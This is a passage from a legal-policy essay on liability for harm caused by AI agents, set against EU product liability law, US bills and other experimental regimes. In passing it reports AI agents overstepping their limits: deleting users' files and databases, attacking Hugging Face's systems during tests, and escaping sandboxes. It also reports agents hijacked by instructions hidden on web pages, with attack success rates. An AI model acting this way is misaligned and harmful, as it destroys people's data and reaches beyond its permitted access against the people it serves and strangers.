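Under Recital 31, warnings and other information cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect. This greatly weakens an argument developers could make, that a preview label is part of how the agent is presented and so nobody is entitled to expect it to be as safe as a finished product. Under the same recital, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. A user skipping the sandbox setup instructions is at least as easy to foresee.

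The developer could still rely on the word "otherwise" and argue that an agent which is reliable inside a sandbox was never defective, so the warning did not have to make up for a defect. Similarly, a chainsaw is not defective merely because it cuts, and people learn partly from its instructions how to use it safely. This argument would be more convincing for a tool aimed at security researchers than for one offered to the general public for tidying up their laptops. Google made a related argument about its search summaries in Munich and lost.

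The notice that the Cyber Resilience Act requires could also hurt the developer. Under Article 10 of the Directive, a court presumes a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The notice is a written admission that the software does not comply with such requirements. The developer could reply that the Act allowed the release, but the claimant seems to have the better argument, because Article 4(3) only prevents member states from blocking a beta and does not treat it as compliant.

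### Contract terms and the user's own fault

Article 15 of the Directive prevents a developer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. The liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms, which have a $100 minimum, would therefore not limit a claim under the Directive. Section 18 of the American Restatement has a similar effect, but only for bodily harm, whereas Article 15 also protects claims for damaged property and private data.

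A usage warning matters more under Article 13, which allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A developer can therefore use its advice about sandboxes as evidence that the user was careless, even though the advice does not make a defective agent safe.

Under the Directive, compensation is not reduced because a third party was also at fault. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page and a defective agent follows them, the developer owes the injured person the full amount and can try to recover some of it from the attacker. The same applies if a user's carelessness contributes to a stranger's injury. In the Key Largo case, the Florida jury made Tesla pay 33 per cent of the losses because the driver was responsible for the rest. Under the Directive, the victims could have claimed full compensation from Tesla.

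### Updates and evidence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control, so a developer will rarely be able to use the defence for an agent it hosts. The Directive does not require companies to issue updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act requires them to issue security updates.

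Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It will seldom help a developer that released a preview before finishing testing, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not what the developer knew. Usage warnings can defeat this defence too. Microsoft could hardly argue that the danger of hidden instructions was undiscoverable after describing it on its own website.

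People harmed by an agent may have trouble proving what went wrong in the United States, but the Directive makes proof easier in the European Union. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer fails to do so. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

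National laws may differ on these points. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts omit the word "excessive", so claimants there may find it easier to trigger the presumption. Finland also plans to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, as the Directive allows.

### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses. The Directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. According to Januschewsky, the €500 minimum for property damage no longer applies. Someone who suffers any of these kinds of damage can also claim for the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages after an injury.

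European rules on defective products do not cover purely financial loss. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

The Directive restricts claims for data more than claims for physical property. A freelancer who uses one laptop for work and for family life can claim if an agent causes the laptop to catch fire, because the Directive excludes only property used *exclusively* for professional purposes. But the freelancer cannot claim for files used even partly for work, because Recital 22 excludes such data. PocketOS could not claim for its booking records, both because it is a company and because the records were business data.

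Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is also a company. A private person harmed by an internal test might have a better chance, since the Directive treats a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer. But the company must also have put the software into service, which means using it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A test on servers in California would probably not count, even if the agent damaged someone's computer in France.

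### Which countries have passed the necessary laws

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

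Germany has since enacted its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had published a draft, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

The delay matters to consumers because a person normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. A court in a country that missed the deadline would have to interpret its existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible. This may let the court treat an agent as a product, but it is less likely to create a new right to compensation for deleted data. The consumer might have to sue the state for missing the deadline.

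### Deleted family photographs

Suppose a developer releases a free preview agent in January 2027. A woman in Germany installs it and asks it to remove duplicates from a folder of family photographs. The installation guide advises users to run the agent in a sandbox on a copy of their files, but she ignores this. The agent deletes 6,000 photographs that were not duplicates, and she has no other copies. A data recovery firm charges her €1,200 and recovers most of them.

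She can claim under the German law. The agent counts as a product even though it was free, and she did not use the photographs for work. Deleting unique pictures after a request to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The developer could point to the preview label and the advice, but neither makes a defective agent safe. The developer's liability cap has no effect.

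Her failure to follow the advice could still reduce her compensation. If the court assigned her 30 per cent of the fault, she would receive €840. It might assign her more fault if the advice had filled the screen before the agent started, or less if the advice appeared on page 12 of the guide and required technical knowledge.

She might receive less if nobody could recover the photographs. She would have no recovery bill, and the Directive leaves compensation for non-material losses to national law. German law awards such compensation mainly for harm to a person's body, health or freedom, so she would probably get nothing for the photographs' sentimental value. A good backup would also reduce her claim, because under recital 20 deleted data is not a financial loss if the owner can restore it at no cost.

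Suppose the same agent deletes the archive of a wedding photography company, which pays €1,200 for data recovery and refunds €40,000 to its clients. The company has no claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can claim. A self-employed photographer is a natural person but could not claim either, because the pictures were business data. The couples probably could not claim from the developer, since the photographer was using the files professionally. They would have to rely on their contracts with the photographer.

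The company could still sue the developer for breach of contract or negligence. The disclaimer and the cap would matter again in that suit, but they may not be fully effective. German courts review standard terms even between businesses and generally refuse to enforce a clause that excludes liability for gross negligence. But the developer's terms may specify that another country's law applies.

If the agent had instead overheated a 3D printer and started a fire that did €100,000 of damage to a neighbour's home, the neighbour could claim the whole amount from the developer. The user's decision to ignore the advice would not reduce the claim, because the neighbour was not responsible for that decision.

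### Calls for a second liability law

In 2022 the Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove that someone's fault had caused harm through AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with agents, including some during testing, have revived the debate. In an interview with Jahangir, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argued for a renewed European approach.

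*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagree over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member of the Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The Product Liability Directive already covers both the charger and an AI agent that causes a house fire. A new law would matter more to businesses such as the wedding photographer's, which cannot claim under the Directive.

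## Experimental drugs, aircraft and spacecraft: when the law lets users accept the risk

European law lets companies release unfinished software on certain conditions, but leaves them liable for any harm it causes. The United States has older rules for medicines in trials, experimental aircraft and private spacecraft. In each field, volunteers accept some risk, but the company or pilot must do much more than attach a label.

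### Experimental medicines

Comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts is the closest thing in US law to a special liability rule for experimental products. It covers products that nobody can make safe with present knowledge. Its main example is the Pasteur treatment for rabies, a vaccine that often had serious side effects but was worth selling because the disease is almost always fatal.

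The text, reproduced in the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k* (2002), treats "many new or experimental drugs" in the same way. Doctors have too little experience with such a drug to be sure it is safe, but the experience they do have must justify selling it despite a known risk. If the company also prepares the drug properly and gives a proper warning, it is not strictly liable for the harm.

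Hoffman's *Unavoidably Unsafe Products* explains that, despite this protection, an injured person can still sue for negligent design or negligent failure to warn, and that strict liability still applies to manufacturing defects, such as a contaminated batch.

Courts have disagreed about which drugs qualify. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court protected all prescription drugs from strict liability for their design, partly because it feared that companies would otherwise develop fewer drugs. Courts in other states decide drug by drug. In *Drug Design Liability*, Henderson and Twerski trace how the comment at first blocked design claims and then weakened under pressure from claimants' lawyers. Section 6(c) of the Restatement (Third) introduced a different test, under which a drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would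 not prescribe it to any class of patients.

Comment k applies only to products that cannot be made safe, and a developer can often make an agent safer with a sandbox or a delay before deletions. This weakens the argument that an agent preview is like an experimental drug because nobody has used it long enough to know all its dangers. Comment k also requires the benefit to justify the risk, which is harder to show for an agent that tidies folders than for a rabies vaccine. Even if the argument succeeded, the developer would still face negligence claims.

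Comment k may also discourage companies from studying risks. In the *William & Mary Law Review*, George Horvath examined how courts apply it to medical devices, which caused as many as 83,000 deaths in a recent decade. He argues that lawsuits can push manufacturers to produce costly information about risks, but that courts are making this increasingly unlikely.

### What volunteers in drug trials agree to

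*Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires researchers to tell volunteers the purpose and length of the study, the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits and any alternative treatments that might help them. If the risk is more than minimal, researchers must also explain whether injured volunteers will receive compensation or medical treatment. Volunteers normally sign a form approved by an institutional review board (an ethics committee) and can leave the study at any time without penalty.

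Section 50.20 forbids any wording in the consent form that waives, or appears to waive, volunteers' legal rights, or that releases the researchers or the company from liability for negligence. In draft guidance from 2011, OHRP and FDA, the federal agencies that oversee such research, applied the ban to wording that even appears to release someone from that liability. The clause in which OpenAI accepts "no liability" for beta services would therefore be illegal in a trial's consent form, and a $100 liability cap probably would be too.

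Suppose two volunteers each suffer liver damage that costs them $100,000. One has a reaction that nobody could have predicted, and the researchers did everything properly. She accepted that risk, so she bears the loss unless the company promised to compensate her. The other is injured because a clinic carelessly gave him ten times the correct dose. He can claim the full $100,000, whatever he signed. The terms of PocketOS's suppliers don't make this distinction, because their liability caps also cover ordinary negligence.

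Drug trials also start small, usually with 20 to 80 people in the first trial, and even the late ones rarely involve more than several thousand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object before the first trial starts and can halt it later. If the drug may have caused a serious, unexpected reaction, the company must report it within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

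Researchers may sometimes test emergency treatments on people who cannot consent, such as unconscious patients. The treatment must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. The researchers must also consult the community, publicly announce the plan and its risks beforehand, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. OpenAI's tests exposed Hugging Face to a risk without its consent, but no comparable rule required OpenAI to consult or warn anyone outside the company.

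### Experimental aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues experimental certificates, each for a particular purpose, to aircraft without an ordinary safety certificate. eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists purposes such as testing a new design, air racing, sales demonstrations and flying an aircraft that people built for their own education or recreation. A US software company, by contrast, can call a product "experimental" for any purpose and for as long as it likes.

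Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates* reproduces the operating rule, § 91.319, as it stood before changes took effect in July 2026. It imposed these main limits:

- The pilot could use the aircraft only for the purpose on its certificate, and could not run an ordinary commercial passenger or cargo service.
- The aircraft had to stay in an assigned area until someone had shown that it was controllable and had no hazardous features.
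- It could not fly over densely populated areas or in congested airways without special permission.
- The pilot had to tell everyone on board, and air traffic control, that the aircraft was experimental.

Amateur-built aircraft also carry a sign for passengers that is much more informative than a "beta" label. According to EAA's *Changes to Passenger Warning Placards in New FAA Order* (2017), the sign states that the aircraft "does not comply with federal safety regulations for standard aircraft".

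The July 2026 changes allow the FAA to let certain experimental aircraft fly over densely populated areas during all phases of flight, according to FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*. Previously it could make exceptions only for take-offs and landings. FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) shows that these aircraft still may not carry passengers for payment, except on flights that support space operations.

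Section 91.319 does not release anyone from liability. If a careless pilot crashes, an injured passenger can still sue, although the pilot may argue that the passenger assumed the risk. People on the ground have not accepted the risk, so the rule protects them by limiting where the aircraft may fly.

A developer could treat a preview in much the same way by confining the agent to a sandbox and allowing it wider access only after tests show that it behaves safely. A possible equivalent of the duty to tell air traffic control would be for the agent to identify itself to every website it used, so that the site's owner could take precautions or refuse access.

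### Commercial spaceflight

The rules for private spacecraft allow customers to accept far more risk. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from most regulation of the safety of people on board, so that a new industry could develop. The ban was to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). No tourist has died on a commercial spaceflight, but a test flight in 2014 killed one pilot and injured another.

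eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* sets out what the company must tell a customer before taking payment or agreeing to fly them. In writing, it must:

- disclose every known hazard that could cause death or serious injury, and admit that there are unknown ones
- state that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people
- give the number of people who have flown in space and the number who have died or suffered serious injuries on those flights
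- describe the safety record of its own vehicle, including whether it took corrective action after any accidents

Customers must have a chance to ask questions orally before the flight, and must sign a consent form that names the vehicle. The company must test the vehicle, including its software, in flight before carrying any customers. It must also train customers for emergencies.

The information can still be general. Under draft guidance in FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a company that knows of a hazard in an engine's turbo pump need only disclose a hazard in the "propulsion system". The law firm Procido LLP argues in *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind* that customers learn too little, particularly about long-term health effects. Even so, they learn more than most users of an agent preview. A comparable notice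 for an agent would give how many sessions the agent had run, how often it had destroyed data without permission, and which of those faults the developer had fixed.

The company and the customer must also waive their claims against each other. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, each bears its own losses "regardless of fault", except for wilful misconduct. If a mechanic's carelessness injures a customer, causing $2 million in losses, the customer cannot recover that money from the company. A volunteer in a drug trial, by contrast, could sue over a careless injury. Perhaps the difference is acceptable because a trip to space is a luxury, while a patient may have no other treatment left. The statute in govinfo's *National and Commercial Space Programs* ends the waiver for customers on 30 September 2028 unless Congress extends it.

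These waivers do not bind people uninvolved in the flight. The company must insure against, or show that it can pay for, the largest loss the FAA reasonably expects the flight to cause the public, up to $500 million. The FAA disregards outcomes with a probability below one in ten million when it calculates that loss. If claims exceed the required insurance, the government can pay up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, but only if Congress approves the money. For example, if the FAA required $200 million of insurance and debris caused $260 million of damage, the insurer would pay $200 million and the government could pay the other $60 million.

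The insurance also protects customers if strangers sue them. Anthropic's consumer terms do the reverse by making users reimburse the company for such claims.

Congress could not simply copy this insurance scheme for AI agents. The scheme covers only bodily injury and damage to *tangible* property, so it might not cover deleted data and would not cover most lost business. The FAA can estimate where debris will fall, but predicting which servers an agent might reach is much harder.

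The spaceflight exemption was meant to be temporary, but by 2028 the ban on regulation will have lasted 23 years. In 2023 the research organisation RAND recommended letting the ban expire, and the FAA told Congress that it was ready for new safety rules. In April 2025, however, a committee that the FAA had set up to gather the industry's views found no urgent need for new rules because the industry was still young. Spaceflight companies can argue that they have few flights to learn from, but that argument isn't available to the developer of an agent with a million users.

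### The conditions compared

In the table, a typical agent preview is one that any subscriber in the United States can use after accepting standard terms.

| Condition | Drug trial | Experimental aircraft | Commercial spaceflight | Typical agent preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Yes, especially at first | Yes, almost no paying passengers | In practice, but no legal limit | **No** |
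| Specific information | Yes | Partly: passengers learn that the aircraft is experimental | Yes, in general terms | **Partly**: warnings, but rarely failure rates |
| Real consent | Yes, on a signed form | Partly: passengers are told but sign nothing | Yes, on a signed form after questions | **Partly**: a click on standard terms |
| Regulator or ethics board | Yes, both | Yes, the FAA | Yes, but mainly to protect the public | **No** |
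| Reporting of harm | Yes | Yes, for accidents | Yes, for serious mishaps | **Partly**: some laws cover severe incidents |
| Protection of strangers | Limited, as a drug mainly affects the person who takes it | Yes, limits on where it flies | Yes, a safety review and insurance | **No**, unless the developer confines the agent |

A typical preview fully meets none of the six conditions and partly meets three, but some previews do better. In August 2025 Anthropic began testing an agent for the Chrome browser with only 1,000 subscribers. It disclosed that attacks using hidden instructions had succeeded in 23.6 per cent of its tests before it added new protections and in 11.2 per cent afterwards. At first, that preview met the condition that there be few participants, and it gave users specific figures to judge the risk by.

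### Whether the comparison asks too much of software

Developers can object that software is much easier to fix than a drug or a rocket, and usually less dangerous. Suppose a million people each run an agent once a day, and a bad update makes it delete the wrong files in one session in 10,000. About 100 people a day would lose files, but only about 25 would if the developer fixed the fault within six hours. Most of them could restore their files from a backup, whereas liver damage from an experimental drug can be permanent.

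Official approval would also be slow. If a developer updated its agent every week and each version needed a 30-day review like the FDA's, four newer versions would be ready before the first was approved. Small developers might stop offering previews, and users would then find the same faults in finished products.

An agent's danger depends on the access it has. An agent that can only read copies of holiday photographs can do little harm. With the wrong access token, the same agent could delete a company's live database, and with control of a 3D printer it could start a fire. A quick fix protects the next user but doesn't restore deleted files. It may also come too late for third parties. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

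The objection is convincing against requiring an ethics board to approve every preview. Even in drug trials, the board can simplify or waive the consent process if the study involves no more than minimal risk, would otherwise be impracticable, and does not harm volunteers' rights. Similarly, a short notice may be enough for an agent that works on copies inside a sandbox. An agent with live passwords and open internet access would need a small group of testers, published failure rates and prompt reporting of harm.

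The objection is much weaker when it comes to protecting strangers. A user can accept a risk to her own files, but she cannot accept one on behalf of someone whose server the agent might attack. A developer can block its agent's access to other people's systems by default, or buy insurance for damage to them, without a 30-day review.

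## US bills on liability and disclaimers

Congress has set conditions for private spaceflight but not for AI agents, though its members have proposed several bills on who should pay when AI causes harm. One would void many of the contract terms that developers rely on. Another would give developers immunity if they disclose a product's known faults. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

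### What the AI LEAD Act would do to contract terms

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would treat nearly every AI system as a product, including an agent that runs on the developer's servers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. In the press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin spoke mainly about chatbots and children, but the bill also covers software that takes actions.

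Section 201 bars developers from using terms that waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from the AI. Courts could not enforce such terms in either consumer or business contracts. The rule would probably defeat class action waivers and Anysphere's requirement that customers sue in one of two Texas counties. Its effect on liability caps is less certain. Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, summarise the section without explaining which limits are unreasonable. A court would probably reject a $100 cap in a consumer's standard terms but might uphold one that two large companies had negotiated.

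The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule should not block these claims. Suppose an agent deletes a self-employed photographer's archive and she has to refund $40,000 to her clients. Under the bill, she could claim the full amount if she proved a defect or carelessness. OpenAI's current consumer terms would limit her to a few hundred dollars if she had a $20 monthly subscription.

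PocketOS might gain much less from the bill. Section 301 lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue. It does not mention companies, although the bill's definition of a claimant includes them. PocketOS could still sue under state law and argue that section 201 voids Anysphere's liability cap in that suit too. Railway's cap would still apply, because a storage service is not an AI system.

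### What a claimant would have to prove

Section 101 makes a developer liable if the claimant proves that the harm resulted from any of the following:

- careless design, where a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk
- careless instructions or warnings
- a promise about the product that the developer did not keep
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way

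Liability for a defect is strict, so the developer would have to pay even if it had taken all possible care. The section makes no exception for previews. It also treats almost any definite statement about a product as a promise, which would help customers who relied on Anysphere's advertised guardrails or on OpenAI's assurance that Operator would ask before buying anything.

A claimant does not need to propose an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this term. The bill's definition of design includes any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would find it hard to argue that an agent's surprising behaviour was not part of the design. California's § 1714.46 already blocks a similar defence.

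The bill does not cover harm from internal tests, because a claimant must show that the product was defective at the time of "sale or distribution". OpenAI, for example, had not distributed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Defining the intended use as "inside a sandbox"

The bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system, even a consumer at home. Section 102 makes a deployer liable as if it were the developer when the deployer substantially modifies the system or "intentionally misuses" it contrary to its intended use. If the developer doesn't specify an intended use, courts infer one from the product's market and how the developer distributed it. Developers would therefore have a good reason to specify an intended use, such as "for use only inside a sandbox".

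Suppose a freelance programmer turns the sandbox off, and her agent breaks into another self-employed person's online shop, causing a $50,000 loss. If the developer had sold the agent for general programming without specifying an intended use, turning the sandbox off would probably not count as misuse. The court would then have to dismiss the claim against her if she asked, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. With the sandbox clause, she could remain a defendant, and the jury might assign her 60 per cent of the fault.

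The developer's share would then be $20,000, but the developer might still have to pay the full $50,000, because the bill makes each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss, so a court would have to decide what the phrase means.

The clause would not release the developer entirely. Section 101 covers foreseeable misuse, and a developer that tells people to use a sandbox evidently expects some of them not to. Section 102 also requires *intentional* misuse, and someone who never opened the sandbox setting has hardly misused the agent intentionally. If the developer's advertisements showed the agent working on live systems, the shop's owner could also argue that the developer really intended it to be used that way. But this argument might fail, because under the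 bill courts consider the market only when the developer has specified nothing. Congress could solve this by requiring courts to consider the advertising and the default settings in every case.

If the agent had destroyed the programmer's own files instead, the clause would do less to reduce her claim. Section 102 makes deployers liable to other people, and the bill has no rule on a claimant's own fault. A court might apply the state's comparative fault rule, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. Section 102 could thus restore some of the protection that section 201 takes away from a developer, but mainly against claims by strangers, whereas today's disclaimers protect it mainly against users.

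Section 201 also does not clearly forbid a developer from requiring users to reimburse it for third parties' claims, as Anthropic does in its consumer terms. A court might decide that the developer is still liable to the third party under such a clause, which only changes who finally pays.

Users face another risk under section 302. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable for everything the developer would have owed. The programmer could then owe the full $50,000 even if she had used the sandbox correctly. She could seek reimbursement from the developer, but would recover little if the developer was bankrupt. A US firm that built its product on a foreign company's model would run the same risk.

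### Whether a beta notice makes a danger obvious

Developers do not have to warn about a foreseeable risk that would be "open and obvious" to a user with ordinary knowledge. A developer might hope to meet this test by showing a full-screen beta notice before every session.

This would probably not work. A danger is normally obvious if people recognise it without being told, as with a sharp knife. A notice is a warning if users know about the danger only because of it, and the bill requires a warning to give enough information about the foreseeable risks and safe use. Users can't learn about deleted backups or instructions hidden on a web page from the word "beta". Microsoft's description of hidden instructions would be a much better warning.

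A risk can become obvious as ordinary users learn about it. After enough news stories about deleted databases, a court might decide that the danger is obvious to programmers, even if it is not obvious to people who use an agent to sort photographs. The bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to users under 18.

Even if this argument succeeded, it would defeat only the failure-to-warn claim. The photographer could still argue that the agent should have asked before deleting her archive. Strangers could lose more, because the test is what the *user* knew. If the danger was obvious to the user, a stranger harmed by the agent could not claim that the developer failed to warn the user.

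### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking

In autumn 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is hard to use against the developer of a rogue agent because it requires knowledge or intent.

The proposal sets different tests for operators and developers, according to Taiwanese journalist 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the plan as covering "reckless design", which would be harder to prove than a lack of reasonable precautions.

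If 葉's version is right, the bill would be stricter with developers than with users. A programmer who skimmed the installation guide and never turned on the sandbox would be careless but probably wouldn't know that her agent was about to break into a server. The developer could be liable because it should have known.

The main provisions that 葉 lists do not mention usage warnings or contract terms, and disclaimers would not bind a prosecutor. A warning that an agent might attack other computers would still be evidence of what the developer knew, and of what a user who read it knew. Advice to set up a sandbox looks like a weak precaution if the developer could have enabled the sandbox itself.

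The bill would not help most users whose own agents cause them losses. At PocketOS, for example, the agent used a token the company had created, so a court might not regard the deletion as hacking.

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had. A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to introduce it.

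### The CLAIM Act and strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Members circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Stanciuc reports that the act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

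The difference would matter most when a careful developer loses control of an agent. If agents escaped from a well-built sandbox and cost a company $500,000, neither negligence law nor the Hawley–Murphy bill would help the company, because the developer's precautions were reasonable. Under Trahan's approach, the company could recover the money if the final law covered companies and financial losses.

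A developer could no longer cite its warnings as evidence of care in its defence. But it might still use them to blame a user, unless the law prevented juries from dividing the fault. If a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on the user, in a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, the company would recover only $200,000 from the developer.

Courts might impose strict liability in some of these cases without new legislation. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues this in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). He relies on *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that people who keep something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage if it does. Desai thinks a lawyer could use the rule against a company whose AI escapes a sandbox.

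The American version of the rule does not cover activities in common use, so calling a system "experimental" could hurt its developer by suggesting that few people use it. A public coding agent with a million users may well be in common use, but a test model that almost nobody outside the company can use is not.

### The administration's preference for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, like David Sacks, prefers existing liability law to new rules. He told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered companies to disclose incidents immediately and to remedy "any and all harm", according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). It threatened unspecified consequences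 for companies that did not comply.

A good argument for relying on existing law is that courts can apply old principles to new products without waiting for Congress. The Key Largo jury, for example, held Tesla liable with no special statute on driver assistance. Georgetown professor Paul Ohm praised this flexibility at the Senate hearing where he compared agents to employees.

But existing law often doesn't make the creators liable. Liability caps can leave a customer like PocketOS bearing nearly all of its loss, and a hacked company that lost only money may have no claim. If Bessent wants developers to pay in these cases, Congress or the states will have to change the rules on disclaimers, financial loss and knowledge. Ohm himself asked Congress for strict liability when a cyber incident involving AI kills or seriously injures someone, and for a new right to sue under the hacking law.

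Some Republicans also want new legislation. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Objections to strict liability

Critics fear these bills would slow American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back the AI industry and the economy. At the hearing, Republican senators stressed competition with China.

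Developers object more specifically that they cannot supervise what each user connects to an agent. Strict liability could make a developer pay for harm it could not have prevented with reasonable precautions, and a small company might be unable to insure itself against claims from anyone its users' agents might harm.

This objection is convincing if a user has rewritten the agent to defeat its limits, and the AI LEAD Act partly reflects it. Under the Act, the claimant must still prove a defect, and the developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. The objection is much weaker if the harm comes from a default setting, because the developer chose that setting. Some AI companies also support the Act, including Bria AI, which makes image generators and is listed as an endorser by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

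### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect a developer from civil claims over AI errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model and tell professionals about its known limitations and failures.

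NBC News reported that the immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Lummis's office argued that current rules discourage innovation by exposing developers to "unbounded legal risk", even when trained professionals use their tools.

Under this bill, a warning to one person could defeat another person's claim, much as OpenAI's warnings to Riehl helped defeat Walters's claim. Suppose an accountant's AI agent files a tax return with an error that costs the client $80,000. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the client could sue only the accountant, even though the client had never seen the developer's documentation or accepted its terms.

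Lummis's approach makes some sense, because professionals are trained to check such work, owe duties to their clients and often carry insurance. They resemble the experienced bus company in *Scarangella*, which could judge the need for a reversing alarm better than the manufacturer. Most programmers need no licence, so the bill would probably not apply to companies like PocketOS. The bill also suits AI that drafts documents better than agents that act, because an accountant can correct a draft tax return before filing it, but an agent may file the return before the accountant has read it.

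## How the division of liability changes spending on safety

Lummis's bill would protect developers from some claims so that they release more products, while Trahan's is meant to make them take more care by having them pay for more harm. Both depend on developers responding to liability. Economists have modelled that response for decades, and their method shows when a disclaimer or warning leads a developer to spend too little on safety.

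### The standard model of accidents

Because preventing accidents costs money, economists look for the level of care that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of an accident that causes a loss of 100. With no care, its probability is 15 per cent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 per cent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 per cent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

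An injurer that never has to pay for accidents takes no care, because care costs money and saves it nothing. Under strict liability the injurer pays for every accident, so its costs equal society's and it chooses moderate care.

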